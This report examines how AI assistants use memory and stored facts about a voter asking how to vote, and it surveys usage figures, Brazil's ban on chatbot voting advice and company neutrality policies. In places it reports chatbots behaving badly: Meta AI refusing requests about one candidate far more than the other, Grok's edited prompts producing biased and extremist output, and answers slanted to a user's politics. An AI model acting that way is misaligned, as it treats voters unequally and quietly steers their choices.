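# How AI assistants should use what they know about a user who is deciding how to vote

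## How an assistant comes to know a voter, and what voters ask it

AI assistants are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Over the past few years, their makers have added features that carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Some of these users now ask how to vote, so each company has to decide what its assistant should do with the information it has about them. The assistant could ignore all of it, use only what the voter has offered for that purpose, or use everything.

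Carol, a hypothetical voter, rents an apartment in Ohio, and her rent has gone up twice in two years. She has used ChatGPT for about a year, mostly for chores. In March she pasted in a page of her union contract and asked how overtime worked. Before Easter she asked for help choosing a reading for her church. She has never discussed politics with it. A week before the 2026 Senate election, she opens a new chat and types: "I rent, and the cost of living is what worries me most. Who should I support for the Senate?"

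### How information about Carol reaches the model

The model stores no information about Carol between chats. When she sends a message, the software around the model assembles the text it works from, drawing on several places. Everything in that text about her is her user context.

An assistant's most obvious source of information about a voter is the current conversation. Carol has just said that she rents and that prices worry her. The assistant could also learn from her follow-up messages or a photograph of her ballot.

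Users can also write custom instructions in ChatGPT's settings, which OpenAI says are for telling ChatGPT what it should know about them and how they want it to respond. The instructions apply to every new conversation until the user changes them, and OpenAI limits the longer fields to 1,500 characters. Carol has never opened this setting, but another voter might have written "I'm a libertarian, skip the pleasantries" there a year ago and forgotten about it.

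The details about the union contract and the church reading come from memory, the feature that carries information from past chats into new ones. OpenAI's 2026 product announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of saved notes, which it wrote during a conversation when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and compiles what looks useful without being asked. The 2026 version is built on that process and keeps one summary of the user, which it revises as time passes. For example, in August it changes a trip planned for July to a trip taken in July.

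According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response, so a stored item does not automatically enter every answer. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search. In principle, Carol's union job could affect which pages about the candidates the search finds, before the model starts its answer. She can inspect some of this on a summary page and in a list of sources that may appear under a reply. But OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response.

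The last source is account data. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a research group at Princeton University, notes that even with memory off, models can often see the user's full name, approximate location and usage statistics. Carol's location is useful because it shows which Senate race she means. Her surname doesn't help with that, but it might lead the assistant to guess her ethnicity.

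### The product and the API

The system prompt and any filtering the company applies also shape the answer, though neither is about Carol. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the company places before the conversation and that users do not normally see. It can set the tone, list the tools the model may use, and give rules for sensitive subjects such as elections.

These layers are part of the consumer product, the app or website that Carol uses. Software developers reach the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. The developer writes the system prompt or leaves it out, and the model receives none of Carol's past chats, her account name or her town unless the developer supplies them.

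Most tests of chatbots on politics have used the API, which is cheap and easy to automate, but its answers can differ from those users see in the chat interface. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, some through ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface and some through the API, and graded how the models handled a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The older model, GPT-4o, showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API, and in the chat interface it pointed the user towards outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. The study concerned mental health and did not test questions about elections. Memory cannot explain the gap, because Kirgis and colleagues used fresh accounts and temporary chats. The system prompt, the filters or some undisclosed difference between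 the models must have produced it. They also tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. An API test of voting advice therefore leaves out Carol's history, and its results may differ even from what a user with no history would see.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The assistant learned what it knows about Carol in very different ways, and she would expect some of it to count much more than the rest.

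Carol's worry about the cost of living is a stated priority, because she mentioned it for the purpose of this question. But both Senate candidates will say that they want lower bills, and she has not said whether she favours rent control, more building, lower taxes or something else. From this, the assistant can tell which subject to compare the candidates on, but not which of them she would prefer.

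A stated identity is a party, ideology or group that the voter names. Carol has named none. If she had written "I'm a Republican, who should I support?", the assistant would have had a strong hint about how she would vote but known little about why. Identities also describe people only roughly, so an assistant that relies on one alone can serve a voter badly. For example, Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration.

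Carol's union job and church are stored facts, which she mentioned months ago for reasons unconnected with politics. She did not ask ChatGPT to keep them, which is typical. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from eighty ChatGPT users. According to *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an overview in the Columbia Journalism Review, the system had created 96% of the entries without an instruction from the user, and 28% held data that European privacy law treats as sensitive. That category includes political opinions, religious beliefs and trade union membership, so both of Carol's facts would qualify. The sample was small and the model, GPT-4o, is now old, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same split in a larger set of 7,051 memory updates, with users requesting under 5% of them. Both results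 fit poorly with OpenAI's description of the early system as one that saved information only when given strong cues.

Inferred traits are views or characteristics that Carol never stated but the assistant guesses. It might guess from the union contract that she leans Democratic, and from the church that she opposes abortion and leans Republican. These guesses conflict, and either could be wrong. The system may store some guesses in memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* describes "psychological memories", entries about how a user thinks and feels, such as a note that someone fears failure when making career decisions. Such an entry isn't always a guess, since the system may record, unprompted, something the user said. Other guesses are never stored, because the model makes them while composing the answer, from stored facts that look harmless individually. Carol could find nothing about politics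 in her entire memory summary and still get an answer that relies on a guess about her politics.

In other settings, this kind of inference makes memory useful. OpenAI says good memory should pick up "implicit preferences", and gives the example of a user who lives near San Francisco and should get local suggestions. Few people mind if an assistant uses their address to suggest a restaurant. Using their union membership to suggest a Senate candidate is the same kind of inference, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is equally harmless.

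### What voters ask

An assistant can answer many election questions knowing nothing about the voter except an address. States United's *AI and Elections* lists the practical ones: when the primary is, where to vote, and who is on the ballot for governor.

The requests reporters collected in 2026 go further. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a story that first ran in the New York Times, Mia Taylor of Los Angeles photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" When Claude declined, Taylor, a liberal Democrat, asked for links to respected progressive groups and for help with strategy, and got a recommendation in the mayoral race. Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, wanted to know which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his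 ballot and asked Claude which of them best fit his values. Rikki Powers in Baltimore wanted only bullet points on each candidate, and checked some of the links.

Chris Johnson's request is the simplest to handle because he supplied the standard himself. Siebelink's is more open, since "my values" could mean values typed into the chat or values the assistant is supposed to have learned already. An assistant with memory can act on either reading. Carol's question falls between the two. It is also an ordinary question, and the Algorithms+Elections Project asked ChatGPT almost the same one through real users' accounts when it audited answers before the midterms.

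### How many people ask

About half of American adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). Estimates of how many use them for elections depend heavily on the question's wording. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a range from 8% of US adults, which it credits to Pew, to 40%, from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center. Two other American polls are Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) and a Change Research survey reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Dutch figures come from *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) by AlgoSoc, a consortium of Dutch universities. British figures appear in Erikson's commentary *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (2026).

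| Source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, cited by Algorithms+Elections Project | US adults | Use of AI for election information | 8% |
| NCoC and Carter Center, cited by Algorithms+Elections Project | US adults | Use of AI for election information | 40% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | 56% never do |
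| Caucus AI, May 2026 | 1,892 US registered voters | Likelihood of using a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% likely |
| AlgoSoc, October 2025 | 1,220 Dutch citizens | Likelihood of asking AI for advice on candidates, parties or issues | 10% likely, 13% maybe |
| Erikson, before the May 2026 local elections | UK voters | Using a chatbot to decide how to vote | Nearly 5% had; one in seven open to it |

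Survey estimates of how many voters use chatbots depend most on how broadly the question is worded. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for a senator's age has used it to learn about politics, but would never say that it helped them decide how to vote. Changing the label alone can change the result a lot. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 42% of all adults said they search for information with chatbots, but only 13% said they get news from them. Estimates also depend on how often someone must use a chatbot to be counted. In Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% got news this way often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the total is 9% or 25% depending on whether "rarely" counts.

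The Dutch and British figures differ mainly because the Dutch respondents said what they were likely to do, whereas the British 5% had already used a chatbot to decide how to vote. The Dutch question also defined advice loosely and concerned a national election, while the British figure is for local elections. The two countries may hardly differ in willingness, since Britain's one in seven (about 14%) falls between the 10% of Dutch respondents who were likely to ask and the 23% who were likely to or might. AlgoSoc also suspects that people underreport a habit they think others frown on.

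A fair estimate is that by 2026 perhaps one voter in twenty had asked a chatbot for help in choosing, around one in seven expected to look up candidates with one, and about two in five had used one for politics in some loose sense. Young people are much more likely to ask for help. In the Netherlands, 17% of people under 35 were likely to ask, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. In Caucus AI, respondents with no preference in the congressional race were less likely to plan on using a chatbot (9%) than those already backing Democrats (15%) or Republicans (17%).

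### Four views of what Carol should get

People who have thought about Carol's question give roughly four answers.

- The assistant should give no voting advice: it can tell Carol how to register and where to read about the candidates, and it should decline to say whom she should support.
- It should give everyone the same balanced answer, so that Carol reads what any other Ohio voter would read, whatever her job, her church or her party.
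- It should match candidates to the priorities she states, comparing them on the cost of living and naming the closest, and leave the union and the church out of it.
- It should use everything it knows, as a well-informed friend would, and let her work and her faith count towards the answer.

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as whether a company's product should name a candidate at all, and measurement can't settle it. Much of the rest is factual. If assistants often pick the wrong candidate for a given set of priorities, there is little point in matching voters to candidates, and adding more personal detail is unlikely to help much. If memory already tilts answers towards the side a user seems to favour, nobody with a chat history is getting the same balanced answer, whatever the company intends. Declining to advise is neutral only if assistants decline as readily for a conservative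 as for a progressive. The stakes for all four views depend on how much an answer changes what voters like Carol know and how they vote.

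## The case for giving no voting advice

On the strictest of the four views, ChatGPT should not tell Carol whom to support, so her union job, church and rent make no difference. Some people hold this view because today's chatbots make mistakes, but others would hold it even if the mistakes stopped.

### One adviser for millions of voters

Voters have always taken bad advice from friends, but it does limited harm to an election because friends err in different directions. Suppose 5,000 undecided voters in a two-candidate race follow mistaken advice. If each asked a different friend, the mistakes would mostly cancel out, and the net gain for either candidate would typically be about 70 votes (the square root of 5,000). If they all asked the same assistant, and its mistakes all favored one candidate, that candidate would gain 5,000 votes. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of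 people who ask. A company could also create such a bias by accident, in a model update that no voter notices.

Assistants make mistakes about elections. The campaign group Eko put the same 25 questions about Brazil's 2026 election to four chatbots in June and July, posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. Lopes (2026) reports in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that Meta AI gave partly or wholly wrong answers 24% of the time, ChatGPT and Grok 12%, and Gemini 8%. Some answers also changed with the voter's politics. The set of questions was small, and many well-informed neighbours would get more than 8% wrong, but a chatbot's errors can reach voters across a whole country.

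The advice is also hard for anyone else to check. A newspaper endorses a candidate in public and prints its reasons, so the other candidate can reply. Carol's answer appears only on her screen, and the tenant next door may get a different one. Writing for Brazilian civil society groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues argue in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (2026) that this privacy makes errors, bias and unequal treatment harder to detect. Carol can't reconstruct the reasons either. She can ask ChatGPT why it chose a candidate, but the reply is more generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

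Users also can't easily tell advice from persuasion. If a friend works for a campaign, Carol can discount what the friend tells her. But a comparison of two housing plans looks the same whether the model chose its facts fairly or happened to pick the three that flatter one candidate. To notice the difference, Carol would have to know which facts were missing, and then she would have little need to ask. AI companies also have political interests. *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election* (Michelotti and Dourado, 2026) reports heavy lobbying by the technology industry against Brazil's AI bill. This objection applies even if no company tilts its assistant on purpose, because Carol has no way to rule that out a week before she votes.

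### Brazil's ban

Brazil has turned this view into a rule. Its Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, judges disputes about them, and issues detailed regulations before each one. On 2 March 2026, its seven justices unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755*, which amends the standing rules on election propaganda.

The new paragraph applies to providers of artificial intelligence systems "or equivalent technology", even when the user asks for something it prohibits. One clause prohibits ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. The next prohibits giving opinions, indicating an electoral preference, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone politically, "directly or indirectly".

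Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the resolution, said the ban on recommendations was meant to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. That reason doesn't depend on accuracy, so an assistant that recommended a candidate would break the rule even if it always picked the one closest to the voter's priorities.

If Carol lived in São Paulo, ChatGPT could not lawfully name a candidate for her. It probably could not answer Chris Johnson either, the Atlanta Republican who asked which candidate was the most libertarian, because it would still be ranking candidates, even if by his own standard. The words "or equivalent technology" also leave some doubt about whether the rule covers voting advice applications, which score parties with simple arithmetic.

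The amendment itself sets no fine for breaking the ban. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer quoted in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, explained that the court can fill in the details of existing law but cannot create new penalties or offences. The court has instead relied on supervision and on court orders backed by daily fines.

The TSE supervises services through compliance plans. Its Ordinance 463 (2026), published on 30 July, requires a plan from online services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including those that generate content with AI. The plan must give specific measures, deadlines and expected results. A company's own declaration does not count as proof of compliance, and the court's president can order a technical audit. Smaller services must still obey the ban, but they only have to file a plan if the court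 asks for one.

### What the ban achieved before the vote

The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering the forbidden questions in April. *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), measured the change more systematically. Its researchers opened new free accounts with seven chatbots and asked each who was running, whom to vote for, who would be best for president or governor, and who would be best on crime, health or the economy. They did this in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May.

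| Chatbot | Answers with ranking, March 2026 | Answers with ranking, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The rise that makes the ban look as if it backfired came entirely from Meta AI. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta had replaced the model behind its assistant in April, and the assistant, which used to block election questions, began to answer all of them. The other changes are hard to interpret because the percentages are consistent with only about eleven scored answers per chatbot in May. If so, ChatGPT's increase was a single answer. The safest conclusion is that the ban had little visible effect over two months.

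The reason may be partly practical. João Victor Archegas of ITS Rio told Courthouse News that companies would struggle to build a separate version of a model just for an election, and that it is very hard to make foreign platforms obey Brazilian rules. Neisser doubted that the court would have a working relationship with OpenAI in time. But OpenAI and Anthropic joined the court's programme against disinformation in July, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026).

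The pressure increased as the vote approached. Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reported that by 5 September electoral prosecutors were investigating the technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms. OpenAI, Google, Meta, X and several others filed compliance plans, but the court was still reviewing them in mid-September, three weeks before the first round, according to Souza's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026). Souza does not list Anthropic, Perplexity or DeepSeek, whose chatbots had all ranked candidates in May. These three companies may fall below the five-million threshold.

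Meta faced the best-documented penalty, which did not concern a recommendation. A coalition in the presidential race complained that Meta was restricting the reach of its posts and neglecting other duties. The court issued an urgent order with seventeen instructions, one of which required Meta AI to apply the same criterion to both remaining candidates. *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* (Fontes, 2026) reports that on 22 October, three days before the runoff, prosecutors asked for Meta to be fined for disobeying the court, citing problems with its AI among other things.

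Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze's vote in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, written after the runoff, cites Meta's own data showing that Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before Meta corrected the problem. Bellizze set the fine at R$7.5 million for late, partial and opaque compliance with the order as a whole, most of which dealt with posts and advertisements. He based his vote on a general duty of care for the integrity of elections and did not find that Meta meant to favour anyone.

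This case is awkward for supporters of refusal because a chatbot that discusses one candidate freely and almost never discusses the other in effect favors one side, even if it never recommends a vote.

### A Dutch warning and the companies' own policies

The Netherlands reached a similar position by much weaker means. A week before the parliamentary election of October 2025, its data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent that use. It gave two reasons in *AP warns* (2025): the chatbots it tested kept naming the same two parties, and nobody could see or verify how they worked.

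Both reasons concern the technology as it is now. The Dutch authority wrote that chatbots are "not currently suitable" as voting aids, and that systems that give voting advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI, including accuracy and consistency. It also praised two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, because they use a method anyone can check to show where parties stand. A chatbot that did the same might satisfy the Dutch authority, but it would still break the Brazilian rule.

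Companies have also chosen to refuse voting advice without a law requiring it. In 2024 OpenAI said it had worked to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users asked it to. Its current plan for Brazil lists safeguards against vote recommendations and electoral favouritism, according to Souza. The plan also cites usage policies that prohibit people from using ChatGPT to promote political campaigns, but those policies cover what users may produce, not how ChatGPT should answer Carol. OpenAI acknowledges in the plan that its measures cannot guarantee accurate or error-free results.

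Meta AI's block on election questions in March was the most outright refusal of all, but it was gone by May. A company can drop a voluntary policy without notice whenever it changes models, which is a fair argument for making the policy law if one thinks it is right.

### The voters who lose most

Someone who follows politics closely loses little when an assistant declines to give voting advice. People like Robert Siebelink, who had 61 candidates for governor on his ballot, lose more, as does someone with two jobs and one free evening before the election. Refusal may also favour skilled users. After Claude refused Mia Taylor's request, she reworded it and got a recommendation, but a less practised user might have given up.

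Supporters reply that these voters are also the least able to notice a bad answer. Boselli and colleagues make this point about people with little media literacy, who may trust a false statement because it sounds right. This reply is good if assistants are often wrong, but it weakens as they improve, and supporters then have to rely on the argument from scale alone.

The other reply is that an assistant can refuse and still help by sending the voter to official sources. This works well for questions of procedure. Agência Brasil's *TSE cria ferramenta de IA para acesso a informações das eleições* (2026) reports that the TSE has its own AI tool, which answers questions about voting, excusing an absence, poll workers and the election rules. Those answers don't help anyone choose. The court also publishes candidates' records and programmes on a website, but a programme is the candidate's own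 account, and the voter must still read several of them and work out how they differ, which is the work Carol wanted the assistant to do.

Chatbots don't reliably refer users to official sources, either. In ITS Rio's May test, about 30% of answers mentioned an official source, up from 12% in March. Gemini did so most often, but without a link.

So official sources answer the objection for voters who want to know how to vote, but mostly don't help those who want to know whom to vote for. This is less of a problem in countries with a good voting advice application. In the Netherlands, an assistant can refuse and send people to StemWijzer, which compares the voter's own answers with the parties' positions. If Carol gets only the address of her election office, she is little closer to a decision.

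### Where a list becomes a recommendation

Any answer that names two candidates has to name one of them first, so it is unclear which answers are lawful under Brazil's ban on "prioritising". There was no settled case law when ITS Rio ran its tests, and its researchers chose a strict reading, under which any ranking counts as prioritising, whatever the criterion.

Three of the replies they collected show how much depends on that choice. Asked about crime, Grok told the user to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence, which is clearly a recommendation. Asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name and cited polls and betting odds, answering a question about merit with a forecast of who would win. Claude declined to say who would make the best president, explained that the choice belonged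 to the voter, and then described the candidates, starting with the leader in the polls. Most people would call that a refusal, but ITS Rio uses it as an example of ranking.

The resolution can be read strictly or leniently. The word "prioritise" and the ban on indirect favouring support the strict reading, but Nunes Marques spoke only of recommending candidates when he explained the clause to the other justices. On the strict reading, even answering "Who is running for president?" is risky, while on the lenient one Claude's answer is allowed and the 78% in the table greatly overstates the number of violations.

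The order of the candidates is easier to fix than the completeness of the list. An assistant can shuffle the names for each user, so that any advantage from coming first cancels out across voters, as friends' mistakes do. Listing every candidate takes more effort, since few of the chatbots mentioned those who were low in the polls.

Shuffling the order of candidates doesn't change what a reply says about them. In a reply about the governor's race in Bahia, Meta AI summarised what social media users were posting. It quoted slogans supporting the sitting governor, then reported strong mobilisation for the main challenger along with complaints about violence, poverty and hospital queues under the governor's party. The reply recommended nobody, but a reader could easily come away leaning towards the challenger.

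The arguments from scale and opacity apply as much to a summary like this as to a recommendation, because a summary also reaches many voters privately and they cannot see what it left out. Someone who finds those arguments decisive should want assistants to say nothing about candidates, as Meta AI did in March, but few people go that far. Anyone who allows assistants to describe candidates needs a way to judge whether the descriptions are fair, and a ban on recommendations does not provide one.

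## The case for the same balanced answer to everyone

Supporters of the second view consider a description of the candidates fair if the assistant would give it to any voter who asked the same question, whatever that voter's politics. They think ChatGPT should tell Carol everything relevant about the Senate candidates without favouring any of them, and should write the same comparison for a renter who has never joined a union or been to church. It can discuss the candidates for as long as Carol likes, but it should leave the choice to her.

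### Why a voter's politics should not change the substance

A candidate's record is the same whoever asks about it. Suppose ChatGPT tells a union member that a senator voted against a housing bill, and tells a landlord that the senator voted to control spending. Both statements may be true of the same vote, but each user is missing information they need to judge it. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes a similar case in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* (2025). A user who cares about trans inclusion asks whether the government should restrict gender-affirming care for minors, and the assistant, relying on the user's history, gives only the best case against restriction. The user never learns that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. Knowing this might not change the user's mind, but it would help them talk with someone who disagrees.

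An answer that is the same for everyone is also easier to check. If every Ohio voter who asks about rent gets the same comparison, a reporter or a rival campaign can ask the question once, see roughly what thousands of voters have seen, and complain publicly about any mistake. If the answers vary with each voter's history, outsiders can check only a sample of them.

Supporters of refusal worry that if the shared comparison leaves out one candidate's housing plan, every voter who asks will miss it. A shared answer is easier to check, but whether that makes up for this drawback depends on how quickly somebody notices the omission.

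Anthropic shares the worry about scale in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character it wants its model to have. It suggests that Claude treat its answers as policies, by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. The exercise is meant for requests that a few people might misuse, but it suits voting questions too, because a thousand renters who sent Carol's message would agree that prices are a problem but disagree about almost everything else.

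If Carol's stored facts count as part of her message, the thousand imagined senders are all churchgoing union members, and the best response to them may differ from the best response to renters in general. To get a common answer, the company has to decide to leave those facts out of the exercise.

Some evidence suggests that voters want information more often than a recommendation. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly one election conversation in fifty, the user asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. The share of voters who ask for a recommendation must be higher than the share of conversations in which someone does, since a person who uses Claude every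 day needs to ask only once. But a balanced comparison would answer most of the election questions that Claude gets.

### What the companies have written

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted versions of this view. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI summarizes the part that applies to politics as keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". ChatGPT should not manipulate users, or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them in one direction.

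The second half of that phrase raises the question of what counts as the user taking control. The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule in an earlier version. Mowshowitz's review of the October 2026 version, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), explains that users can override user-level principles explicitly, whereas guidelines also give way to implicit signals. If the objectivity rule is still at the user level, Carol can get a progressive's view of the race by asking for it, but a union contract in her chat history should not change the answer, because it is at most an implicit signal.

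The October version also adds a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history to adjust its answers, but not overgeneralise from that history, override the details of a request or reveal private information. Where possible, it should work the history in silently or naturally.

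That silence is polite when someone asks for a restaurant, but it is a problem in a voting answer because Carol couldn't tell that her church had affected the comparison. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgment in place of the user's, which supports leaving the church out. OpenAI's election policy does not mention memory.

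Anthropic asks for much the same neutrality in its constitution for Claude. It wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. Claude should lean towards balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. It should generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do.

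Carol asked for an opinion, so that last rule does not settle her case. Anthropic lets Claude keep its views to itself, but it also considers deliberately vague answers dishonest when they are given to avoid controversy. Claude could therefore tell Carol that it won't choose for her, but it should not pretend that the candidates are too similar to tell apart.

Anthropic is also less clear than OpenAI about whether a voter can turn the balance off. Under its constitution, an operator (a business that builds on Claude) can turn off the default of giving balanced perspectives, for example in a debate practice tool. The constitution doesn't include this default in its examples of those that users can turn off, but both lists are only illustrative.

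For elections, Anthropic promises in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude will treat different viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. The system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai includes instructions on political neutrality. Neither this policy nor the constitution's passage on political topics mentions memory or explains what Claude should do once it knows which party a voter supports.

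Google's Gemini may come closest to following this view in practice. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic (July 2026), a Washington Post test the month before found that most chatbots' answers leaned left and that Gemini gave both sides more often than any other chatbot.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has also written neutrality into its instructions. When Hall built a prototype with a neutral default, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, was one of the models for it, alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic. But The New Republic lists several times when xAI's interventions pushed Grok the other way. One edit told Grok not to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. In July 2025, after xAI rewrote the prompt to welcome politically incorrect claims, Grok spent much of a day praising Hitler. Days later, reporters found the new Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before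 it answered controversial questions. A company can abandon neutrality with a few lines of text.

### Neutrality as a federal rule

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which bars federal agencies from buying models that fail a test of ideological neutrality. The order gave companies a reason to show that their models could pass. Fortune (2025) reported that in November Anthropic was publicising Claude's even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

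The administration published further guidance in December 2025. Hall quotes its main rule, which forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The underlying order covers government purchases, so it does not directly govern ChatGPT's reply to Carol. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to build every version of its model to the same standard.

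Chris Johnson, the Atlanta Republican who wanted the most libertarian candidate, clearly falls under the exception, because he asked for a judgment by a political standard. Carol's case is harder because she prompted a judgment of some kind by asking whom to support, but did not ask for a union member's or a churchgoer's judgment. The phrase "readily accessible" more naturally refers to the judgment itself, which she would not see if the assistant had used her history silently, though one could argue that it covers her stored facts because she can look some of them up in her settings. The rule also covers only what developers do on purpose, so a model that drifts towards each user's politics because people rewarded agreeable answers in training might not break it.

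Hall reads the exception as allowing slanted answers on request if the user knows about the slant, but worries that the guidance also encourages companies to guess what users want. Hall would prefer that they ask. In the prototype, a user first gets a neutral answer and can then choose to see the question from a named point of view. Other designs would show two viewpoints side by side, or have users pick one before any political conversation. People may ignore an optional extra, resent reading two answers, or forget what they picked months ago. But all of these designs would let Carol see whose perspective she was reading, unlike an assistant that silently used her history.

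The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 1 July, argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations. The FTC's announcement applies this to companies that distort outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". A company could avoid the charge by disclosing its aims, but the law firm Reed Smith explains that it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

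The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on the policy statement, which was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 31 July. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, according to BCLP, another law firm. The advocacy group Free Press objected on the last day for comments. Its press release, *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), calls the proposal an unconstitutional abuse of the agency's authority.

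The proposal also doesn't fit the problem of memory well, because the FTC has in mind a company with a political agenda. An assistant that gives Democrats a Democratic slant and Republicans a Republican one serves no such agenda, though it might well surprise customers who thought they were getting the same facts as everyone else.

If the government enforces neutrality, people with a stake in the elections voters are asking about decide what counts as ideological. The New Republic points out that the FTC's statement mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy, despite the company's record with Grok. It also notes that in July 2025 Missouri's attorney general sent formal demands to four companies because their chatbots, asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, had put Trump last. Such conflicts of interest are a good reason to be wary of government enforcement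 while still keeping neutrality as a norm.

### What readers of both parties preferred

A company might fear that voters don't want neutral answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall tested this by putting thirty political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the answers in pairs and rated their slant, which produced about 180,000 judgments (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

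On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, whose answers were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models had the second strongest, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

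The answers on the death penalty show what readers were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and readers rated it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that the states remain divided.

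When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, readers on average saw less slant, rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model. In the result most useful for Carol's question, which Hall describes separately, Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most.

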